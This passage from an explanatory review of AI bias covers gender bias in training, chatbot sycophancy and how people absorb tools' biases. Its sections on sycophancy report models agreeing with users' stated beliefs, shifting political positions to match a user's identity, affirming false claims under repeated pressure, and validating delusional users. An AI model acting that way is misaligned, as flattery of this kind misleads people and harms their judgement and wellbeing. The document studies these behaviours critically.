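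Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in the newer OLMo 3. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the workers' gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after preference training, and 3.14 times as high after a last stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. If the worker had been a woman in half of the base model's stories, she would be a woman in 76% of them after the last stage.

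The example answers do not explain this shift. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and when they mentioned the 15 occupations, they mostly referred to men. By the last stage, the model chose women more often than US labour statistics would suggest in all but the most male-dominated occupations. This exaggerated a stereotype for nurses and secretaries but went against one in many other jobs, so "amplification" does not describe the whole shift. Later training seems instead to have added a new bias to the old pattern, since carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

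Some of the first increase, from 1 to 2.31, may come from the wording of the prompts. A base model cannot follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a story to continue, but gave the later versions a request. The later versions all received the same request, but the margins of error for their three figures overlap.

Chance also affects how much bias a model shows. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small models trained on the same data, differing only in the random numbers used in training. The models' overall preference for stereotyped sentences varied little, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. For stereotypes about physical appearance, however, the highest and lowest scores were 19 points apart. Differences in data cannot explain that gap, although scores can also vary widely when a test has few sentences on a topic.

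Yahia's team also trained models on different data. Two models, each trained on a single collection of text, preferred the stereotyped sentence 61.0% and 61.9% of the time. A model trained on a mixture of the two collections preferred it 63.5% of the time. The increase is only about twice the typical variation between random starts, so it could be chance. If it is real, developers cannot predict a model's bias by averaging the biases of its sources.

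### When the training data are secret

Outsiders cannot compare the output of the leading commercial chatbots with the training data, because they do not have that data. They can compare the output with labour statistics or people's answers, but neither comparison shows whether training exaggerated a bias in the data.

Outsiders also cannot pick out the training passages that most resemble a prompt, the step that removed much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion. Even that check was incomplete, because Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to process prompts, and the training data for that part are not public, so Seshadri's team could not examine them.

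Thaler's team considers it reasonable to expect comparable biases in closed training data. This is plausible for the broad pattern, since much of the text probably comes from the same web, but it is less safe to assume that the size or even the direction of a model's bias will be similar. The first OLMo base model wrote about women too rarely in most occupations, whereas the OLMo 3 base model chose women more often than their share in labour statistics in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia's team checked. The team did not measure OLMo 3's pre-training text, so the reason for the difference is unknown. If two models from the same developer can differ this much, neither is a reliable stand-in for a commercial chatbot.

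A company could answer part of the question without releasing any text. It could publish how often each occupation appears with men and with women in the data for each stage of training, and give auditors the snapshots that Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask for. Auditors would still need to match their prompts to similar passages, but they could tell whether a skew was already in the data.

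## Whether the tools bend to what the user already believes

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, pushes different users in different directions, unlike the bias of an image generator that shows everyone too many male managers. If a chatbot favours the left when talking to left-wing users and the right when talking to right-wing users, its average political lean could be zero, although every user gets a one-sided answer. Auditors who never tell the model who is asking would miss this.

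Someone who takes a chatbot's agreement as independent support for a belief will overestimate the evidence for it, even if the chatbot is only reflecting a human bias, as the mirror view holds.

### How a mild taste for agreement can become a habit

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five chatbots were consistently sycophantic. They also examined the kind of data developers use for preference training, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Raters sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

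A mild taste of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick the agreeable one 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. Preference training then pushes the chatbot towards the agreeable answer, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is:

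new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × 1.5^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. A chatbot that used to agree half the time would agree 60% of the time with β at 1, 88% at 0.2 and 98% at 0.1. Real training never exactly reaches this ideal, and raters also reward accuracy when they can recognise it. Still, a chatbot can come to agree with users far more consistently than its raters would.

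AI tools may go along with users' beliefs for reasons besides preference training. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a model may treat a stated hypothesis as a request for supporting examples. A program trained to continue text may also favour whatever is consistent with the conversation so far.

### What the wording of a question brings back

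Even a tool that never flattered anyone would return different evidence for different questions. Batista and Griffiths describe research by Leung and Urminsky in which people searching the web often typed narrow terms that reflected what they already believed, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". The search engine returned results that matched their wording, and they did not recognise that wording as biased.

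A chatbot writes new text to fit the request, so its answer can be more one-sided than any existing page. A list of caffeine's risks is a fair answer to someone who asked for the risks, and it misleads only if the user later remembers it as a summary of the research.

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, compared the effect of asking a model for one-sided evidence with that of merely mentioning a belief. They chose ten topics, including abortion, climate change, the French Revolution and the angles of a triangle, and wrote two opposite beliefs about each. Every prompt began with one of these beliefs, introduced by "believe" or "think". Some prompts told the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the user's view, and then asked a yes–no question. Others gave no such instruction and worded the question either to match the belief or to contradict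 it.

This gave 160 prompts. The researchers sent each prompt ten times to each of six models, three of which they ran at two levels of reasoning, for a total of 14,400 responses. The table gives the results for each model, using the higher reasoning level for the three that had two.

| Model | Followed the instruction | Went against it | Sided with the stated belief | Went against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
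| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 14.0% | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 17.5% | 54.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 25.0% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 27.5% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 32.5% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 39.7% | 51.5% | 48.3% |

The baseline is 50%, because the user holds each belief in half of the prompts and its opposite in the other half. A model with a fixed opinion will side with the user half the time, whether its opinion is right or wrong. A model that answers "no" to everything will too, so the yes–no bias in Huang's study cannot distort this result.

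Subtracting the percentage of answers against the user's belief from the percentage in favour gives a rough estimate of how many answers the belief determined. The difference is 13 points for Qwen, the model that agreed with users most, and averages about 5 points across all six models. The subtraction matters most for Gemini, which favoured the user by 8 points. It sided with the user in almost exactly 50% of its answers, which would look unbiased on its own, but it avoided taking sides in 7.6% and so went against the user in only about 42%.

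Adas and colleagues found a statistically significant lean towards the user's stated belief in Qwen and GPT-5 Nano. In their discussion, they name Claude instead of Qwen, but their results do not support this. They also found a significant lean on four of the ten topics: climate change, freedom of speech, LGBT rights and the Second World War. Their tests are somewhat lenient because they treat ten answers to the same prompt as independent evidence.

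The researchers conclude that all the models consistently tend to reinforce users' confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. This is too strong for the prompts that merely stated a belief, where the effect was small and in four models could have been chance. Instructions had a much larger effect, but following an instruction is different from flattery. A student preparing for a debate, for example, may ask for only one side of the evidence, knowing that this is what she will get. Half of the instructions also told the model to challenge the user, so obeying them meant disagreeing.

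But the instructions did lead to false answers. Each prompt ended with a plain question, such as whether DNA carries genetic information, and half of the instructions on factual topics pointed towards the wrong answer, so a model that always answered correctly would have complied 50% of the time. Compliance was 63% for the question about DNA, 68% for one about gravity and 75% for one about whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees. The models must therefore have given the wrong answer in at least 26%, 36% and 50% of the cases where the instruction pointed to it. Some defended a "no" to the triangle question by citing curved surfaces, on which the angles do not add up to 180 degrees. More reasoning made almost no difference. Without an instruction, a stated belief had no clear effect on the answers to any of these three questions.

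Other studies have found more agreement with false beliefs. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Wang and colleagues in which models agreed with incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average. That figure is hard to compare with the 5 points above without knowing how often the models would have chosen the same wrong answers unprompted. Batista and Griffiths also cite Fanous and colleagues, who found sycophancy in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases. Most of that sycophancy did not replace a correct answer with an incorrect one, which happened in only 14.7% of cases.

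### Telling a model the user's politics

A user's political identity seems to move models much further than a single stated belief. Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, at the University of Campinas (UNICAMP) in Brazil, tested 21 models in Portuguese on 56 pairs of opposing political statements. The models rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They did so once without any information about the user, once after a line saying that the user identified with the left, and once after a line saying that the user identified with the right. The researchers calculated:

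position = average of (rating of the right-wing statement − rating of the left-wing statement)

chameleon index = size of the shift for a left-wing user + size of the shift for a right-wing user

Positions run from −4 (fully left) to 4 (fully right). If a model's position is −0.5 with no information about the user, −1.5 for a left-wing user and 1.5 for a right-wing user, it has shifted by 1 and 2 points. Its index is the sum of those shifts, 3 out of a possible 8.

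All 21 models shifted towards the user's politics. Without information about the user, 20 of them scored left of zero, but most crossed to the right when told that the user was right-wing. The user's politics often made more difference than the choice of model. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions. Larger models did not clearly shift more or less than smaller ones, and Llama 3.1 8B shifted the least.

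Most models moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones. The statements, which language models had written, could explain this. If the right-wing statements were more extreme, a model would have to change its ratings more to endorse them. The same problem affects the starting positions, so Soares and colleagues sensibly treat the movement as their main result.

These shifts are much clearer than those in Adas and colleagues' study, possibly because most political statements have no correct answer for a model to stick to. Another possible reason is that the researchers put the line about the user in the system prompt, where developers normally give a model its instructions. A model could therefore treat the line as a request to adapt its answers, since a developer would have little other reason to include it.

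La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, writes that the answers omitted facts and opinions the user would dislike. The experiment cannot show this, because the models could reply only with one of five ratings. It does show that they endorsed different opinions for different users, which is itself worrying in a tool that people consult about politics.

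A chatbot's memory could produce the same effect in everyday use. Soares and colleagues sent each question without any conversation history. Some chatbots keep notes about their users, and the model can receive these notes with each new message, as Fabes and colleagues explained. A note that a user supports the left might then affect an answer about taxes, even if they had not mentioned politics for months. If so, people could get more agreeable answers the longer they used a chatbot, and a test with a new account would not detect this.

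### Repeating a falsehood

Users can also pressure a model within a single conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona repeated each of 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green" and "All spiders are venomous to humans", to seven models 50 times in a row.

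Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed a falsehood in 0.08% of its responses, or 4 out of 5,000. GPT-3.5 did so in 12.3%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and the others in less than 1.5%. These figures slightly overstate how often the models affirmed the statements they were given, because they include responses that rejected the statement but contained another significant falsehood. GPT-3.5 did get worse under pressure, affirming 3 of the 100 statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time, and it sometimes switched back and forth.

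The University of Arizona news release *Study* reports that all seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics. This may help explain why a user's false belief about gravity has little effect, while one about a difficult medical question might have more. When a fact appears many thousands of times in a model's training data, the model has strong evidence against a user's claim that contradicts it. Sycophancy is therefore likely to be worst on obscure topics, where users are least able to notice it.

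In the release, senior researcher Marvin Slepian says that the same flaws went unfixed throughout the three-year study. Its own figures suggest a large improvement after GPT-3.5, but all seven models are now old, so they are a poor guide to current ones. A Russian news article, Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, describes Stanford University research which found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. But sycophancy was one of three weaknesses that had grown stronger.

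### How true evidence can mislead

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without making a single false statement. Batista and Griffiths explain this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what the user knew before, d₁ is the new evidence, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The user's new belief in h depends on their old belief in it and on how likely d₁ would be if h were true. An unbiased chatbot draws d₁ from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws it from the world as it would be if the user's own hypothesis, h*, were true.

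Suppose a user wonders whether a supplement improves sleep. Studies will find a benefit 75% of the time if it works and 25% of the time if it does not. The supplement does not work, but she starts out 60% confident that it does, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Each study that finds a benefit triples her odds, because that result is three times as likely if the supplement works, and each study that finds no benefit divides them by three. The table shows her belief after a typical set of four studies from each kind of chatbot.

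| How the chatbot chooses studies | Benefit found | No benefit found | Her belief that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 3 | 14% |
| To fit her hypothesis | 3 | 1 | 93% |

Every study in the table is real, and her only mistake in reasoning is to assume that the chatbot chose the studies at random. If she knew that it had chosen them to suit her, she would learn nothing about the supplement from the selection and should stay at 60%.

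Batista and Griffiths also prove a result about groups. Imagine 100 people who all give the supplement a 60% chance of working. In proportion to that belief, 60 tell the chatbot their hypothesis is that the supplement works, and 40 that it does not. After each sees one study chosen to fit their hypothesis, the 60 put the chance at 69.7% on average and the 40 put it at 45.5%. The average for all 100 is still exactly 60%. After many such studies, the 60 will be almost certain that the supplement works and the 40 almost certain that it does not. They will all be far more confident, but the share who are right will depend only on what they believed at the start.

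### A guessing game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. They gave a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that followed the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might show 8-10-12, while one told to contradict it might show 2-8-14.

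| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about the choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. They also lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable, since most still had the wrong rule. But more of them dropped out before the end, which may have made the group look a little more successful than it was.

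The other differences in success are less certain. The gap between confirming and contradicting the guess could be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths call the ordinary and confirming chatbots' success rates equivalent, but their test counted any difference of up to 11.9 points as equivalent, and that is twice the ordinary chatbot's success rate. The changes in confidence are more persuasive, because the ordinary chatbot's result is close to the confirming one's and far from the others'.

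The choice of examples probably held people back more than the compliments did. A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about the sequences, and 11.8% of this group found the rule.

The experiment had no group that played without a chatbot. In the original puzzle, people proposed their own sequences, and most tested only those that fitted their guess. The ordinary chatbot may therefore have only failed to correct this bias, and the experiment doesn't show that it made the bias worse.

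### What agreement does to people

According to Batista and Griffiths, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic afterwards, and they judged the sycophantic answers to be better. This doesn't necessarily mean that they learned anything false. In the British trials by Luettgau and colleagues, instructing GPT-4o to support whatever the user believed did not change how much people learned about political facts. Sycophancy may strengthen opinions more easily than it changes beliefs about facts.

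*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of personal advice. It tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 descriptions of harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that supplied Cheung and colleagues' everyday dilemmas. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average, and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

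Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was 0% and an increase from zero can't be expressed as a percentage. The 0% also results partly from how they chose the posts. If a new group of people judged the same posts, some would side with the writer. The researchers report that their finding holds with other human baselines, including online workers, but the size of the gap depends on which baseline is used.

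The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which the Reddit community had found them at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who received support felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism.

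The imagined disputes provide better evidence about accuracy, because a large group of people had judged the participant to be wrong. In the real conflicts, nobody outside knew who was at fault, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right. The experiments also compared support only with criticism, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery rather than criticism, or what would have happened if people had not asked a chatbot. The researchers left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as support.

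Participants trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair", although it had only taken their side. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know chatbots flatter them but do not realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic (Stanford University, 2026). In the supplement example, this means noticing that the chatbot is agreeable but not discounting the evidence it gives.

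### Conversations with delusional users

Some people have developed delusions while using a chatbot. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such people, who had suffered psychological harm by their own account or their family's. About half of the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was conscious.

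The researchers classified more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. In 37.5% of their messages, chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas, for example by describing an idea as worth billions of dollars. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. One user had a chatbot write a message to preserve its "personality" and pasted it into new conversations, where it served as a makeshift memory and continued the shared story.

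These logs show what such conversations look like, but not how common they are, because many of the users came from a support group, some had already appeared in the news, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The logs also can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions, because nobody knows how the same people would have fared without the chatbots. For instance, romantic messages tended to come before much longer conversations, but people who were already deeply attached might both write such messages and talk for longer.

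The study also has no comparison group of ordinary users. A chatbot that tells 19 deluded people that their ideas are important may say the same to millions of others who dismiss it. The 70% includes messages that merely summarised what the user had said, which many people would consider polite. A language model labelled the messages, and in a sample its labels agreed with those of human judges 77.9% of the time. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary on chatbots and mental health, that researchers have not established a direct causal link between chatbots and the deaths and other harms reported in the press.

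Even so, the logs fit the mechanism Batista and Griffiths describe. A person with a strange idea needs someone to point out the evidence against it. Moore and colleagues found that the chatbots sometimes explained such evidence away instead.

### What reduces sycophancy

Cheng and colleagues found that two obvious remedies did not work. A neutral, machine-like reply swayed people's judgement as much as a warm one with the same content. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence.

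Training a model to change its tone can also change the content of its answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher. It was also 6.8 points higher on questions where users stated no belief, so only part of the increase was specific to agreeing with the user. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier may therefore make it less accurate even for users who express no opinion.

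In the guessing game, random sequences worked better than sequences that contradicted the guess. This suggests that a better remedy is to choose evidence without regard to what the user thinks. A chatbot that always disagrees still chooses its evidence according to the user's belief, so it would mislead people who happened to be right. In the supplement example, it would report mostly negative studies to anyone who thought the supplement worked, even if it did.

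Users can partly counter this tendency themselves. Zanoni Dias, one of the UNICAMP researchers, recommends in La Banca's article that people ask for arguments for and against. His team did not test this advice, but the models in Adas and colleagues' study mostly followed instructions to challenge the user, so asking for both sides should have some effect. Asking for evidence is probably safer than asking for a verdict, because the same models sometimes denied plain facts when given those instructions. Users can also leave their own opinion out of the question.

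Starting a new conversation may also help. When Rodriguez and colleagues showed the seven models their own false statements in a new conversation, four corrected all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four errors.

Developers can do more than users because they decide what to reward. Cheng and colleagues want them to reward long-term benefits to users as well as immediate satisfaction, and want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release. The chameleon index could be one such test, since it compares the same model's answers to different users. But a company that removes flattery could lose customers to one that keeps it. Few users want factual errors, as Fortune (2026) points out, but many may appreciate a chatbot that makes them feel better about a bad decision.

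Better factual training will not solve the whole problem. In La Banca's article, Anderson Soares suggests tying answers more closely to factual data, but adds that this is difficult for topics on which there is no consensus. A developer can reward a chatbot for insisting that DNA carries genetic information, but there is no agreed answer to reward when a user asks whether taxes should rise or which of two friends should apologise.

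## Whether people take over the tools' errors

A person can follow a tool's bad advice without becoming biased. A recruiter who accepts a program's lopsided shortlist passes on its bias, but she may judge applicants as fairly as before once she stops using the program. If months of using it have changed how she reads CVs, however, the bias will also affect decisions she makes without any software. Bad advice does harm even when users only follow it, but the amplifier view becomes much stronger if they also learn the bias.

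Most experiments measure only whether people follow advice that is in front of them. Glickman and Sharot, whose task with arrays of faces was used earlier to explain bias, also set out to measure learning. Their experiments had a total of 1,401 participants. In the main experiments, people answered each question before they saw the tool's answer, so any drift in those first answers had to come from earlier rounds.

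### How a slight lean grew

The 50 people in the first group called 53% of the arrays "more sad" when exactly half were. The share was 57% in the first of four blocks and 52% afterwards, so they seem to have corrected themselves with practice.

Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on the group's 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65% of them as more sad. It was slightly more accurate than the people, with 66% of its answers correct compared with 63% of theirs. Out of every 100 arrays, it wrongly classified about 25 as more sad and 9 as more happy. Nearly three-quarters of its mistakes were therefore wrong "sad" answers, compared with just over half of the people's mistakes.

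The researchers suspected that inconsistent labels caused the exaggeration, so they trained the classifier again with other sets of labels.

| Labels used for training | Correct labels | Bias in the labels (points) | Classifier's correct answers | Classifier's bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct, except for 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
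| Random, with a slight lean to "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

When nearly all the labels were correct, the classifier could learn to answer from the faces, and a bias of 3 points stayed at 3. When the labels were random, the faces were no help in predicting them. The classifier's best guess was then always the more common label, as with the blurred kitchen pictures, so it called every array sad. People's answers fell between these extremes. The same small human bias can therefore pass through training almost unchanged or determine every answer, depending on how much random error the labels contain.

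Next, 50 new participants judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them more sad. They then judged 300 more in six blocks. For each array, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer for two seconds, and could then change their own. They switched 33% of the time when the classifier disagreed. In a separate test, people who could change their answer without seeing another answer did so 4% of the time.

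More worryingly, the answers participants gave before seeing the classifier's shifted toward "sad". They called 51% of the arrays more sad in the first block and 61% in the last, by which point they had picked up about three-quarters of the classifier's lean. The faces may have begun to look sadder to them, or they may have learned to say "sad" when unsure; these answers fit either explanation. Their 11-point lean also doesn't mean that they made more mistakes than before, since the classifier was a slightly better judge than a typical participant.

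For comparison, the researchers built a chain of people only. A second group studied 100 arrays along with the first group's answers, then judged ten new ones alone and called 55% of them more sad. A third group saw the second group's answers the way others had seen the classifier's. They called 51.5% of the arrays more sad, compared with 50.6% beforehand, and their answers did not drift over the six blocks.

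This comparison favours the amplifier view, but less strongly than it seems to. The people in the middle of the chain leaned by 5 points and the classifier by 15, so the last group of people in that chain had much less bias to adopt.

### What difference the name "AI" makes

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with the labels swapped, which let them partly separate the effect of the tool's answers from the effect of its reputation. One new group saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from another participant. Another group saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

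| Real source of the answers | Source participants believed in | Switched when it disagreed | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 33% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Classifier | Person | 17% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11% | no significant change | no significant change |

Whether people switched their answers depended mostly on the label. When they disagreed with answers labelled as an AI's, they switched about a third of the time, whoever had actually produced the answers. When the label said the answers were a person's, they switched 11% to 17% of the time. Both the label and the content affected how far people's own answers drifted. The third row is the most surprising, because participants who saw human answers labelled as an AI's became almost exactly as biased as the people who gave those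 answers, although the same bias did not spread when the answers were labelled as human.

Participants had a sensible reason to defer to the classifier. If its errors had been independent of a typical participant's, it would have been right in about 53% of their disagreements. Glickman and Sharot accept that learning from a source one believes to be better can be perfectly rational. But a participant who defers for this reason adopts the classifier's bias along with its slightly better judgement, and cannot tell the two apart without seeing the correct answers.

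### Random errors did not spread, and accuracy did

A second task separated bias from random error more clearly. In each round, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. They did 30 rounds alone, then 30 with each of three simple algorithms. The accurate algorithm always gave the right percentage, and the biased one answered about 25 points too high. The noisy one's errors were as large on average as the biased one's, but went in both directions. People decided how much weight to give the algorithm before seeing its answer in each round, so they could not copy it.

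| Algorithm | People's average bias (points too high) | People's average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| Accurate | 1.3 | 13.5 |
| Biased | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| Noisy | 1.2 | 14.4 |

Only the biased algorithm made people significantly more biased, and only the accurate one made them significantly more accurate. The noisy one had no clear effect on bias or accuracy. The distinction between bias and random error therefore matters in practice, because people can learn from a tool only what is consistent in it.

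The algorithm was 25 points too high, but people's estimates rose by only 2. Their average error did not increase, because a 2-point shift is hard to notice among random errors of 15 points. A person could therefore become measurably biased without becoming noticeably less accurate. The shift would matter more if many users of the same tool pooled their judgements, because their random errors would cancel and the shared 2-point bias would remain.

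Longer exposure had a larger effect. In follow-up studies, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks, and their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about a point per block. Another 50 used only the accurate algorithm, and their average error fell by 3.6 points. The second result supports the view that AI tools correct users' errors as much as the first supports the view that they amplify bias.

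Participants were poor judges of how much the algorithms had influenced them. They thought the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot found effects of the same size. This comparison needs some interpretation, because it puts a rise in bias and a fall in error on a common scale. But participants also reported no more influence from the biased algorithm than from the noisy one, from which they had learned nothing.

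### Pictures of financial managers

The classifier and the dot algorithms were built for the laboratory. Glickman and Sharot also tested a tool in public use, Stable Diffusion, by prompting it for photographs of financial managers. White men appeared in 85% of the images, although men of all races make up 44% of financial managers in the United States.

Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times before and 100 times after seeing the generated pictures, which appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds, about as long as people look at an image on a phone. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns called fractals instead chose him 28% of the time before and 27% afterward. The two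 changes differ by about 7 points, with a plausible range from 1 to 13.

The control group rules out the possibility that people choose White men more often simply because they repeat the task. It is harder to say whether the pictures made people less accurate. The combined share of choices for all three men rose from 54% to 58%, further from the American figure of 44%. However, participants were choosing the person most likely to be a manager, not estimating how many managers are men. Someone who believed only that White men were the largest of the six groups could reasonably have picked one every time. The researchers say that the task has no definitive right answer. It is also unclear how much the pictures changed participants' beliefs about the world and how much they changed their idea of what the experiment was about.

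### Choosing candidates with a biased adviser

Many organisations rely on a person to check what a hiring program recommends. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each decision was for one of 16 jobs, half well paid and half badly paid. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so the researchers could discard decisions by people who were not paying attention.

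The recommendations came from a simulated AI. In the moderate versions, the researchers based its bias on how three real language models ranked CVs for the same jobs. The models preferred White candidates for both kinds of job, and the researchers also tested the same bias in reverse. In the severe versions, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated share of shortlists with two White candidates.

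| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favouring White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favouring the others | 25% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| The others only | 9% | 14% |

People showed no significant preference without advice or with balanced advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Their choices were slightly less biased than the AI's only when its advice was completely one-sided.

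Because every shortlist had at least one candidate from each group, the 90% means that a White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and an equally good candidate from the other group had about a 55% chance. With no bias, both would have had a 75% chance. The 90% is easily misread as the share of interviews that went to White candidates, which would be a larger gap. The actual gap is still very large, given that people worked for only four minutes with a program they had no reason to trust.

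The experiment was well suited to revealing such a gap. Because the CVs were equally good, participants could use the AI's recommendation to break a tie without passing over a better candidate. When candidates differ, recruiters have reasons to overrule the AI, and its influence may be smaller. Most participants were also not professional recruiters. Senior author Aylin Caliskan, who also led the study of word vectors, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that privacy makes access to real hiring data "almost impossible."

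The round without advice also always came first, so Wilson and colleagues measured how far people followed the AI, but not whether they kept its preferences once the advice stopped. Their results provide substantial evidence about human review as a safeguard, but none about whether reviewers become biased themselves.

As one part of the table shows, people followed the AI as readily when it favoured Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs as when it favoured White ones. Neither their scores on an implicit association test nor their stated beliefs about race predicted their choices. This is hard to explain on the mirror view, because if the tools only brought out prejudices that people already had, advice in line with a stereotype should have worked better than advice against it. The result gives some support to the corrective view, because it means that a program's advice could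 also counteract a prejudice.

*How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary findings that a high AI score helped male candidates more than female ones, and that raters' own attitudes to gender affected their ratings. If these findings hold up, even a program that gave men and women the same scores could produce unequal results, because people would act on a good score more readily when it belonged to a man.

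### Summaries that change the tone

Shoppers who read only a summary of product reviews cannot check it against the originals. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews. The summary's tone (positive, neutral or negative) differed from the original's in 26% of cases. They then had 70 people read reviews of products such as headsets and radios, either in the original or as summarised by the models. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

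UC San Diego's news release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, describes this as customers being "32% more likely" to buy. The difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%. More seriously, the release makes the result sound typical of summaries in general. As Alessa and colleagues told the paper's reviewers, the experiment used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The same participants would also pay 4.5% more for the product, a far smaller effect than the one on whether they would buy it.

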